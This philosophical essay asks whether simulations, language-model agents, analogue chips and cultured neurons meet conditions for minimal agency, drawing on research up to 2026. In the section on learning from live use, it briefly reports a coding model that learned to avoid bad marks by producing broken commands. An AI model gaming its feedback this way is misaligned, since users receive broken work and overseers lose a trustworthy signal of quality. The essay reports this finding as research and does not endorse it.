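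The argument from privacy doesn't apply to agency, because we can observe an agent steering and feeding as readily as we can observe rain. The comparison with patterns applies better, and Chalmers's idea of an organisational invariant explains why. Addition is an organisational invariant because it depends only on how states lead to one another, whereas rain also depends on what the states are made of.

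Two of the three conditions for minimal agency, being a distinct individual and being the active party, seem to be ones a simulation could actually meet, just as a simulation of addition really adds. Both are relations that the states of a computer can stand in. The norm is the difficult condition, because Barandiaran and colleagues derive it from precariousness. A program could be precarious if that means only that a process would stop without the others, but if it means that matter would decay, a program could only represent it, as a weather simulation represents rain.

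### Chains, gliders and habits

Researchers have been building self-maintaining systems inside programs since 1974, when Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of autopoiesis, their word for self-production. The model has three kinds of particle on a grid:

- A catalyst turns pairs of substrate particles into links.
- Links join up into chains, and a chain can close into a wall around the catalyst.
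- Links eventually decay into substrate.

Substrate can pass through the wall, but links and the catalyst can't, so new links collect inside. When part of the wall decays, one of these loose links can fill the gap.

In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela found that the published rules weren't enough to produce this result. The original program contained an undocumented rule that stopped loose links near the wall from joining together. If they had joined, they couldn't have been used for repairs. The catalyst never decays, so the model doesn't have to make all its own parts. The model also does nothing to regulate its surroundings, so it is at best a self-producing system without agency.

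The cognitive scientist Randall Beer studied an even simpler case, the glider in the Game of Life. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead square comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A glider is a group of five live squares that re-forms one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Its squares depend on one another, since a live square on its own dies at the next step. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer worked out which changes in the adjacent squares a glider can survive and which destroy it, but the glider has no way to avoid the fatal ones.

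*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) describes an automated search for rules under which moving patterns form, hold together and respond to obstacles. Nobody designs a body or a sensor for these patterns, and every response comes from rules about neighbouring points on the grid. The patterns are closer to minimal agency because their behaviour affects whether they survive.

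The most developed example is a simulated robot with two wheels and two light sensors. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, gave it a controller without a task or a reward. As the robot moves, the controller stores records called nodes. Each node contains a combination of sensor readings and motor speeds, the way that combination was changing at the time, and a weight. When the robot gets into a similar state again, nearby nodes make its motors change as they did before. The weight w of each node follows this equation:

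dw/dt = −1 + 10d

Here d is 1 when the robot is exactly in the node's state and drops quickly towards 0 as the robot moves away from it. A node loses 1 unit of weight per unit of time when the robot is far from its state, and gains 9 when the robot is in it. The node's weight stays steady only if the robot spends about a tenth of its time in that state. Egbert and Barandiaran compare this to a path across grass, which lasts only if people keep walking on it. A habit is a loop of sensing and moving that keeps leading the robot back to the nodes that produce it.

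*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) describes a later version in which a node stops having any influence when its weight reaches zero. In one run, a habit formed after about 250 units of time. The robot then dropped it for about 1,000 units, returned to it just before it would have been lost, and kept it nearly to the end of the run. The researchers chose this run because it showed a variety of habits. In some others, the robot quickly settled into one pattern. The program advances in steps of 0.01 units, so these habits form and last without continuous time.

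Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applied the 2009 definition of minimal agency to this kind of model. The candidate for agency is the self-maintaining pattern, not the robot that carries it out. He argued that some of these patterns are autonomous individuals and adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them last. The 2014 paper is more cautious and leaves open whether agency needs a whole network of habits. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) allows for such a network, since it accepts sensorimotor life, as well as metabolism, as a basis for agency.

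### Does anything really run down inside a program?

One reason to doubt that a simulation acts is that, in Egbert and Barandiaran's model of habits, a node's weight falls only because the program keeps subtracting from it. If the programmer deleted that instruction, every habit would last forever. The memory chip stores a weight of zero as securely as a large one, and the computer's electricity supply doesn't depend on which habits survive. Enzymes, by contrast, break down without anyone writing a rule for it. Egbert and Barandiaran themselves say that "there are no thermodynamics in the model".

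But a dependence can be real even if somebody arranged it. The bacterium didn't choose the chemistry that breaks down its enzymes, either. While the program runs, the habit will disappear unless the robot keeps re-enacting it, however an observer interprets the program. One could test this by blocking the robot's movements. Someone could pause the program for a year without the habit fading, but deep cold can pause a worm in much the same way.

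So the habit is precarious under the rules that the computer enforces, but the material that carries it is not. This is enough for the 2009 definition, which requires processes that would run down without one another, but not for Nave, who requires the parts themselves to depend on the activity. When a habit dies, its nodes are gone but the transistors that stored them are intact, like those in the electricity control centre after a blackout. López-Díaz and Gershenson would probably agree with Nave, since they want a theory of agency that stays tied to "material self-production". Either position is consistent, but it seems hard to defend accepting the 2009 definition as it stands and rejecting the habit only because it is in a computer.

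A perfectly simulated bacterium wouldn't metabolise anything or be a real bacterium, but it could likewise be a minimal agent if its stored states sustained one another as the cell's molecules do and regulated how they interacted with the simulated surroundings. Seth considers a similar reply about consciousness, that simulated rain might feel wet to a simulated person. He objects that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. The reply about agency assumes only that states in a running computer really affect one another, which Chalmers defends and few people deny.

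The simulation has to reproduce these dependencies as well as the cell's movements. A recording of an earlier run, like the film of the lift, would only represent action.

### Giving the simulation a body

So far the simulated agents have acted only on other parts of a program. If someone connects a flight-control program to a real aircraft instead of a simulated one, the same calculations turn the aircraft, because it has parts that respond to the program's commands. Muscles similarly need signals from nerves, and nobody says that a nerve only represents the movement it causes.

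A body makes the effects real, but it doesn't give the system a goal of its own. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* gives the example of a self-driving car that takes someone to a restaurant. The hunger is the passenger's problem, not the car's. The paper also admits that if someone built the habit-forming robot, only the link between its sensing and its movement would be at stake, not its wheels and sensors.

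| System | Does it act on anything outside the computer? | What lasts only because of what the system does? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model | No | Nothing |
| Habit in a simulated robot | No | The habit |
| The same habit in a real robot | Yes | The habit, but not the robot's parts |
| A robot that must find its own electricity | Yes | Its activity, but not its parts |
| Living bacterium | Yes | Its activity and its parts |

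Schilling and Krauss argue that consciousness needs a closed loop between a cognitive system, a body and an environment, but that all three could be virtual. One of their examples is a brain in a vat that receives simulated sensations. As they acknowledge, this brain is already conscious, so the example doesn't show that a simulated brain would be. It has a similar limit when applied to agency. A person can make plans and carry them out in a virtual world, as people do in video games. This shows that acting doesn't require physical surroundings, but not that the person could be virtual too.

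A physical body also makes speed matter. If a closed simulation runs a hundred times too slowly, everything in it slows down together and the simulated animal still catches its prey, but if the same program controls a robot, the prey will escape. An agent's dynamics therefore have to keep pace with whatever it acts on. This supports a timing requirement but not the continuity claim, because a program that advances in steps can control the robot if it runs fast enough.

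### Do the ingredients of a mind have to be present together?

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, argues that timing could matter even without a body. Many computers get through their work by taking turns, updating one part and then another. He asks whether a moment of experience could be spread over such a series of updates. His argument uses these definitions, slightly simplified:

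- A state is the complete condition of a system at one step of time. The state at step u is τ(u).
- An ingredient p is a set of states, namely those in which the ingredient is present.
- A statement l is a set of ingredients that could all be present at once.
- A window W is a short series of steps that makes up one subjective moment.

The ingredients can then occur in a window in two ways:

Separately: for every p in l, there is a step u in W at which τ(u) is in p.

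Together: there is a step u in W at which τ(u) is in every p in l.

If the ingredients occur together, each of them occurs, but the reverse doesn't hold. Bennett proves this with three states, a, b and c. Ingredient p is present in a and c, and ingredient q is present in b and c, so they can occur together only in c. If the system is in state a at the first step of the window and state b at the second, each ingredient occurs once, but they never occur together.

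The proof is correct, and Bennett describes an important exception. If each ingredient, once it appears, stays present until the end of the window, all of them will be present when the last one arrives. Computers can easily meet this condition, because a processor can calculate one value, store it and then calculate the next. Bennett's result about sequential machines avoids the exception by requiring the contributors to be active at the same time. If a machine can run fewer contributors at once than an experience needs, they will never all be active together.

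To reach a conclusion about minds, Bennett must also assume that a moment of experience requires all its ingredients at the same objective time. He calls this premise StrongSync. The alternative, WeakSync, allows the ingredients to be spread across the window. (In the May 2026 version, he calls them Chord and Arpeggio.) He supports StrongSync with evidence from brains. In one experiment, fast rhythms in distant parts of the cortex briefly synchronised when people consciously saw a stimulus. In another, a magnetic pulse to the brain of someone in non-REM sleep produced a strong response that didn't spread. He says these findings favour StrongSync but don't prove it.

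The brain recordings may support Bennett's view less than he suggests. The fast rhythms repeat roughly 40 times a second, so each cycle lasts about 25 milliseconds, during which a 3-gigahertz processor goes through 75 million clock cycles. A computer that performs its steps one at a time might qualify if "together" can mean within a few milliseconds, and the recordings don't show that brains meet the stricter standard of exactly the same instant. Bennett also accepts that real machines aren't perfectly sequential, so the practical question is which physical scale counts.

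His argument is about consciousness. Applying it to agency would require a different premise, that the ingredients of an action must all be active at once, and there seems to be little reason to believe this. *E. coli* steers by comparing the present with the recent past. Someone making tea fills the kettle, waits and then pours. Her belief that there is milk in the fridge has to combine with her desire for tea, but it can stay in her memory until she needs it.

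### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, also implies that the hardware matters. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. It measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). The current definition is complicated, but an early, simplified version gives the idea:

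Φ = information that the whole has about its next state − the sum of what each part has about its own

Two switches are each equally likely to be on or off. If each one copies the other, the pair's present state determines both next states, which is 2 bits of information. Each switch's state gives no information about its own next state, so Φ is 2 − 0 = 2. If each switch copies itself instead, the pair still has 2 bits, but each switch has 1 bit on its own. Φ is then 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, and under the theory, the switches are two separate systems.

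The theory requires this calculation to use the physical components, not the software. A conventional computer can simulate a densely connected brain, but its own components are connected quite differently. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay and colleagues, including Tononi, analysed a very simple computer that was functionally equivalent to the small system it simulated but didn't have the same causal structure. According to the theory, the computer broke up into smaller units with little integration. The theory allows that other hardware with the right physical feedback could be conscious, even if it isn't alive.

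The main objection is that no experiment could check what the theory implies about such cases. In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues point out that for any network with feedback loops, a larger network without loops can produce the same outputs over a limited time. The theory gives the second network a Φ of zero, even though both networks would answer every question the same way, including questions about their experience. Defenders reply that researchers should first test the theory on people, who are known to be conscious, and then extend it to machines. This is reasonable, but the verdict on computers then depends on extrapolation.

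Integrated information theory's account of consciousness doesn't rule out agency in a computer, because a system with low integrated information (Φ) can still steer, plan and respond to changes. However, Tononi and colleagues argue in *Only What Exists Can Cause* (2022) that only a conscious, integrated system exists in its own right, and so only such a system truly causes its actions. If they are right, a computer that simulates a person doesn't act, because its small physical parts do all the causing. This argument would apply directly to agency, but it needs a much stronger premise than the theory's account of consciousness does. It would also mean that a river doesn't carve its valley unless the river is an integrated whole. Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to be a distinct individual, but for that they require only that its processes depend on one another.

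## Which machines already have some of these dynamics?

The simulated flies and bacteria were attempts to copy living things. Language models were not designed to do this, but they are the machines people now most often call agents. Whether they have any of the dynamics in the four claims depends on what changes while they run.

### What changes while a language model runs

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights come from training, which normally ends before anyone uses the model. When someone types a question, roughly the following happens:

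1. The program splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. In each layer, the network computes three more lists for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, then averages their values, counting the best matches most. Engineers call this step attention.
3. A second part of each layer, the feed-forward block, transforms the result. The weights here seem to hold much of what the model learned in training.
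4. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the new token.

The text so far is the model's working context. To save time, the program also keeps the keys and values it has already computed. The context and these stored activations grow with every token, but the weights stay the same.

The part that changes isn't small. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each token adds a key and a value in each of 32 layers, with 1,024 numbers in each list:

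2 × 32 × 1,024 = 65,536 numbers

The model has about 8 billion weights, so after about 122,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the stored activations outnumber the weights. But the text and the weights determine all of these activations, so the computer can recalculate them if they are lost. A language model can therefore stop on one machine and resume on another from a file, which no worm has done.

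While producing tokens, a language model satisfies the process claim as well as a chess program does, but nothing happens in it between messages. It clearly does not satisfy the continuity claim, since it advances in steps and its numbers have limited precision.

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, points out that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. It describes the usual design as having two extreme rates of change, with attention responding to every token and the feed-forward weights never changing. A bacterium, by contrast, has many processes that run at speeds between its fastest and its slowest.

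### What an agent can rewrite about itself

Developers turn a language model into what they call an agent by running it in a loop. A surrounding program, the scaffold, lets the model search the web, run code or edit files, and feeds the results back into its context. Many scaffolds also keep notes from one session to the next. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides such a system into five layers:

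| Layer | What it contains | Can the running system rewrite it? | How easily can people inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The basic weights, which give the model its general abilities | No | Only through behaviour |
| Post-training | Further training that shapes its manners, refusals and values | No | Only through behaviour |
| Self-narrative | A file that describes the agent's character and role | Yes, if the scaffold allows it | Easily |
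| Memory | Notes and records of past sessions | Usually | The contents are readable, but their influence is harder to see |
| Weight modification | Changes to the weights that result from the agent's own activity | Only in systems built for it | Hardly at all |

The layers affect one another. A change in the self-narrative can alter what the agent bothers to remember, which can later alter what it does. Tallam tested whether such changes are reversible with a small experiment on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that told it to be decisive and brief, let it build up memories while a user kept asking for speed, and then restored the original description. Another model scored its answers to five workplace problems for how strongly they showed the decisive style:

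| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The share of the change that survived was (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0), or 0.68. This shows that notes from the past can influence an agent even after somebody resets its description. It doesn't show that the new description had a lasting effect, because the agent may have been following the user's requests for quick answers, which its memories recorded. Tallam didn't rule this out by testing an agent that had received the same requests under the original description.

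Tallam uses the term "autopoietic closure" for the point at which an agent's outputs become data that change its own weights. This would create a loop between the agent's activity and its structure, but it is narrower than biological self-production. The weights would stay on the disk even if the agent did nothing, and the agent would not make its own chips.

### Models that learn during use

Some models do change their weights while they work. In test-time training, a model treats the text in front of it as training material. It predicts the next token, checks the prediction against the text and adjusts its weights:

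new W = W − η∇ℓ(W)

Here W stands for the weights and ℓ measures how bad the prediction was. The gradient, ∇ℓ, shows which change to W would increase ℓ fastest, so the weights move a small distance η in the opposite direction.

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) applied this to models with up to 3 billion weights. Their model updates its weights about every thousand tokens, or 128 times over a text of 128,000 tokens. Only the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers change, and each has a second, unchanging block beside it to protect what the model learned earlier. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain older information only in its weights. The initial weights are trained so that the model performs well after the updates.

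As texts got longer, this model's predictions kept pace with those of a standard model that attends to the whole text, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that a more recent version was more than 90 per cent accurate at finding a passkey hidden in texts eight times longer than those in training. The models in that study had at most 1.3 billion weights, small by current standards.

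*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) calls the changing weights "fast weights". The model updates them as it processes earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones. This gives it a timescale between that of a single token and that of its original training. Behrouz and colleagues want models to have a range of such timescales, partly because brains do. In their model, Hope, some blocks change often and soon lose what they learned, while others change rarely and retain it. They report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language.

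The timescales in these models affect one another. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) explains that if all the weights change partway through a text, the stored keys and values no longer match them. The computer then has to process the text again, and a single update on 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 new ones. The paper proposes changing only the weights that produce the queries, which leaves the stored keys and values valid. Engineers can therefore loosen the coupling between timescales when it causes problems, so it is much weaker than the coupling that the scale claim requires.

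In the examples so far, the researchers decide how the model learns. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives the model control over part of this process. Its system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. A standard procedure then trains the model on this material, and an outer loop rewards the model for writing material that improves its later answers.

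| What the model trained on | Correct answers without seeing the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

In a second test, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without the outer loop. Zweiger and colleagues used only eight puzzles, picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that such a system chooses data and settings, but the procedure that turns them into new weights stays fixed.

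In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan went further in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, giving a model access to its own weights and its marked answers to maths problems, and the ability to run itself. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, the 27-billion-weight model found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished its finished answers from those that ran out of space. It then edited its weights to weaken that pattern. After the edit, it got about 32 more of 490 new problems right, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. At least part of the improvement probably came from finishing more answers, not from getting better at maths.

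The team also had the model work on a damaged copy of itself, which is the closest any of these systems comes to self-repair. But stored weights, unlike a cell's parts, don't normally wear out, so the copy had to be damaged on purpose.

Companies are more cautious. The clearest example of learning from live use comes from Cursor, which makes software for programmers. In March 2026 it described how it retrains its coding model on what users do and can release a new version every five hours. After one round of improvements, according to daily.dev, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. The model also learned to avoid bad marks by producing broken commands. The loop depends on the company, which collects the data, trains the new version and replaces the old one. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong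 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar loop that first extracts general lessons from users' sessions and then trains them into the model's weights.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that most companies will start with memories and revised instructions, because people can inspect and undo them. Routine changes to the weights raise harder problems, such as forgetting and deliberate sabotage by users. So most agents in 2026 change their memories and instructions far more than their weights.

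### Agents with no task

If these systems had goals of their own, we might expect to see them when nobody gives the systems a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested this with six leading models of the time. Each model ran three times, for ten cycles each, with memory that lasted between cycles and a way to message a human operator. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note that it received at the start of the next. Szeider told the models, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

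All 18 runs produced organised activity, which Szeider sorted into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 run started with ant colonies and invented a search method in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails. It wrote a program to test the idea and found four bugs by reading its own code. One Gemini run incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle, so it switched to predicting a broader category of action. No run included a request for more abilities or an attempt to continue after its ten cycles.

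The models stuck to projects for ten cycles, which is impressive but weak evidence that they had goals of their own. The instructions called the model an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so exploring was in effect the task. Szeider set the randomness of every model's output low or to zero, which makes it less surprising that three runs from the same instructions turned out alike, although Grok's runs still varied. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training.

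Sebo's point about human goals applies here too, so an origin in training doesn't settle the question. The bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody interfered with the model's project. It would be better evidence of a goal if the model had returned to the project after the operator deleted its notes about ants or suggested another topic, and if the goal had also survived changes in the wording of the instructions. The model's choice also had no consequences for the model, so the experiment couldn't reveal a norm of the kind that starvation gives a bacterium.

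### The case against, and two cases for

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) test language models against the three conditions of the 2009 definition and conclude that the models aren't autonomous agents.

A language model fails the individuality condition, they argue, because people and machines outside it keep it in existence. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. The weights are a set of operations that transform any input, and the same hardware could run other computations. One copy of the weights can also serve many conversations at once, which makes the individual even harder to identify.

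A language model fails the normativity condition because nothing is at stake for it. Its training reduces an error measure that engineers chose. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier answers when asked, but never does so unprompted.

Their verdict on interactional asymmetry is milder. A plain chatbot only reacts to prompts, but each token it writes becomes part of its input, and a scaffold with tools and memory lets it shape what it responds to next. They accept that this partly satisfies the condition, and call the result a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks full of human purposes without having any purposes itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson would agree at least that it has no goals of its own, since they don't count a device as goal-directed when somebody else sets its target.

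Barandiaran and Almendros also acknowledge that language models can comfortably count as agents under other theories, such as one that defines a mind as a system that draws inferences from representations of the world. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has called such systems agency without intelligence, which is almost exactly the reverse of Barandiaran's description.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2026) defends a view closer to functionalism. He argues that to have free will, a system must be an intentional agent, have alternatives to choose from, and control what it does. In his account, a system controls an action if it wouldn't have acted without the intention, and would have acted the same way with the same intention in similar circumstances.

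List borrows Dennett's test of whether treating something as an agent explains it well, but he treats success as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. He can therefore deny that Block's lookup table is an agent even if it passes the test. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units inside language models whose activity tracks where places are and when events happened, roughly as a belief about geography or history would.

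Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, disagrees. He argues that a learned mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes what a language model does, and that drawing a token at random from those probabilities isn't a choice. He is right that randomness doesn't make anyone an agent. His argument about the mapping is weaker, because a complete description of someone's neurons wouldn't show that she had no reasons for voting as she did, and List says the same of a computer's low-level operations. Keshet's main concern is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent to stand by its commitments, but a system could pursue a goal without meeting that requirement.

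In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities that come in degrees, rather than setting a single threshold for agency: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both score low, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is a limited kind of agent. They accept that people set most of the goals of current AI systems, though the systems form their own sub-goals. Their list doesn't include self-production, so anyone who thinks it essential to agency will say that the list covers only what agents can do, not what makes them agents.

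### What long tasks add

Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to say whether language models could even behave as if they were agents. They worried that small errors would build up when no person was there to catch them. Suppose each step of a task goes right 98 per cent of the time and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing 100 steps is then:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

By late 2026, coding agents often finish software tasks that involve well over 100 steps and would take a skilled person a day or more. They can do this partly because they make fewer mistakes and partly because they correct the ones they make. An agent runs a test, reads the error message, changes the code and runs the test again. It also copes with vague instructions and unexpected obstacles, which Jaeger had doubted algorithms would learn to do.

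This weakens two parts of the case against machine agency. The agent notices mistakes without a person pointing them out. The error message prompts the correction, but it appears only because the agent ran the test, much as a bacterium's own swimming changes the concentration it detects. The raw model's lack of memory also matters less when the scaffold keeps notes the model wrote.

Long tasks also provide good evidence for List's account. If someone changes the goal halfway through, the agent adjusts its later steps to suit the new goal. If one method fails, it tries another with the same aim. List's conditions for control require both patterns, which would be very hard to explain by listing the weights.

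However, finishing a long task doesn't show that the goal belongs to the agent. The agent stops when the work is done and is no worse off if the work fails. Greater competence alone won't answer this part of the objection.

A language model's plan may be precarious during a long task. When the model's limited context fills up, many scaffolds have it write a summary and continue from that. A plan that is left out of the summary, and isn't in any other notes, is lost. The plan guides the work, which produces new text, and the plan lasts only if the model keeps copying it forward. This resembles Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated habits, which lasted only as long as the robot kept re-enacting them. If those habits can count as minimal agents, it isn't obvious why such a plan couldn't.

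The resemblance is only partial, because the user's original request usually stays in the context whatever the model does and can restart the plan. The 2009 definition also requires the pattern to regulate its surroundings in ways that help it last. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent the chance to protect a plan that no longer serves the user's request. Without evidence of such regulation, current agents look like good candidates for intentional agency but poor ones for minimal agency. Animals differ, since all those that plan also keep themselves alive.

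### Analogue chips

Ordinary computers lack continuity and self-production, so they can't show which one matters. Other kinds of hardware have one without the other.

Neuromorphic chips are computer chips whose design imitates neurons. Many are digital, but in BrainScaleS-2, developed by physicists at Heidelberg University, each neuron is a small analogue circuit. Its voltage rises and leaks away smoothly, roughly a thousand times faster than a real neuron's. The voltage physically follows an equation like the one that Shiu and colleagues' program had to approximate in steps for the fly, so no program needs to calculate it.

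Benjamin Cramer and colleagues trained networks on this chip in *Surrogate Gradients for Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2022). The chip classified up to 85,000 images a second while using less than 200 milliwatts. Its connection strengths are digital and its spikes are all-or-none, so even this chip is only partly continuous.

Hardly anyone would call the chip a better candidate for agency than a computer that classifies the same images in steps, though it would be one if continuity were what agents needed. The chip has no goal beyond the one its trainers chose, and its circuits stay the same whether it works or not. Continuity makes it faster and more efficient, which would be useful in a robot, but seems to have no bearing on whether the chip acts for itself.

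### Neurons in a dish

Cultured neurons are nearly the reverse case, because they are alive but can't look after themselves. In *In Vitro Neurons Learn and Exhibit Sentience When Embodied in a Simulated Game-World* (2022), Brett Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. Some electrodes stimulated the cells according to the ball's position, and the activity of other regions moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of random stimulation when it missed.

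The cultures' rallies got longer after the first five minutes of play, which didn't happen in the control conditions. Kagan and colleagues suggested that this happened because neurons change their activity to make their input more predictable. Other researchers objected strongly to the word "sentience" in the paper's title. The finding relevant to agency is that the cultures improved modestly at a simple task.

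These cells replace their own proteins and membranes, so they meet the self-production claim in a way that no chip does. They depend on people for nutrients and warmth, but that doesn't rule out agency, since a hospital patient who can't feed herself can still decide what to watch on television. The more serious problem is that the culture's play doesn't affect its survival, because it gets the same food whether or not it hits the ball. A bacterium's swimming helps keep it alive, whereas the culture's behaviour is connected to its living processes only through the experimenters' feedback.

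So living material isn't enough to make a system's behaviour serve its own norms. If Kagan and colleagues are right about the preference for predictable input, it might be a different kind of norm, and it would belong to the cells. The culture would be closer to the bacterium in an experiment where its food supply depended on how it played.

### Computers that can't be copied

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that it can run on a new computer when the old one breaks. Hinton suggested giving this up to save energy. Cheap analogue chips vary, so each would have to learn to use its own quirks, and what it learned would be lost when it broke.

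Cramer and colleagues' network was already a partial example of this, because training with the chip in the loop compensated for differences between the chip's circuits. The robot controllers that Garvie and colleagues evolved on one chip worked less well on another, which makes them an accidental example.

The usual training method needs an exact model of what every layer computes, which isn't available for a chip with unknown quirks. In Hinton's alternative, each layer learns separately to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. In a test, a network trained this way misclassified about 1.4 per cent of handwritten digits, close to the usual method's result. The test ran on an ordinary digital computer, not on such a chip. A mortal chip's learned settings can't be copied directly to another chip, but training the other chip to imitate its outputs could transfer some of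 its knowledge.

A computation of this kind would fit part of the scale claim, because the program couldn't be separated from the physical details of its hardware. It wouldn't be self-producing, though, because a mortal chip that can't be copied could still sit in a drawer for years and work without having to rebuild itself. In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston add this requirement, arguing for machines that have to regulate themselves to persist. Such a machine would be the most interesting artificial test of the self-production claim, but it is still a proposal.

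### The systems compared

The table shows how fully each system has the feature described in each claim. It doesn't show whether agency requires that feature. The bacterium is included for comparison, and it doesn't have every feature in its strongest form either.

| System | Process: is something happening in it? | Self-production: does it make what it depends on? | Scale: are its scales impossible to separate? | Continuity: does it change smoothly? |
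|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming bacterium | Yes | Yes | Partly, since they depend on one another but can be modelled separately for a while | Mixed |
| Language model answering a question | Yes, until the answer ends | No | No | No |
| Agent with a memory | Yes, with pauses | No, though it rewrites its notes and plans | No, though its layers affect one another | No |
| Model that learns during use | Yes, with pauses | No, though it changes some of its weights | No, though its timescales affect one another | No |
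| Analogue neuromorphic chip | Yes, while it has power | No | Partly, if training fits it to one chip's quirks | Mostly, apart from spikes and stored weights |
| Neurons on electrodes | Yes | Yes, in each cell, with food and warmth from people | Partly, as in other brain tissue | Mixed |
| Mortal computer, as Hinton proposes it | Yes, while it has power | No | Partly, because the program can't be separated from the chip | Probably, if it is analogue |
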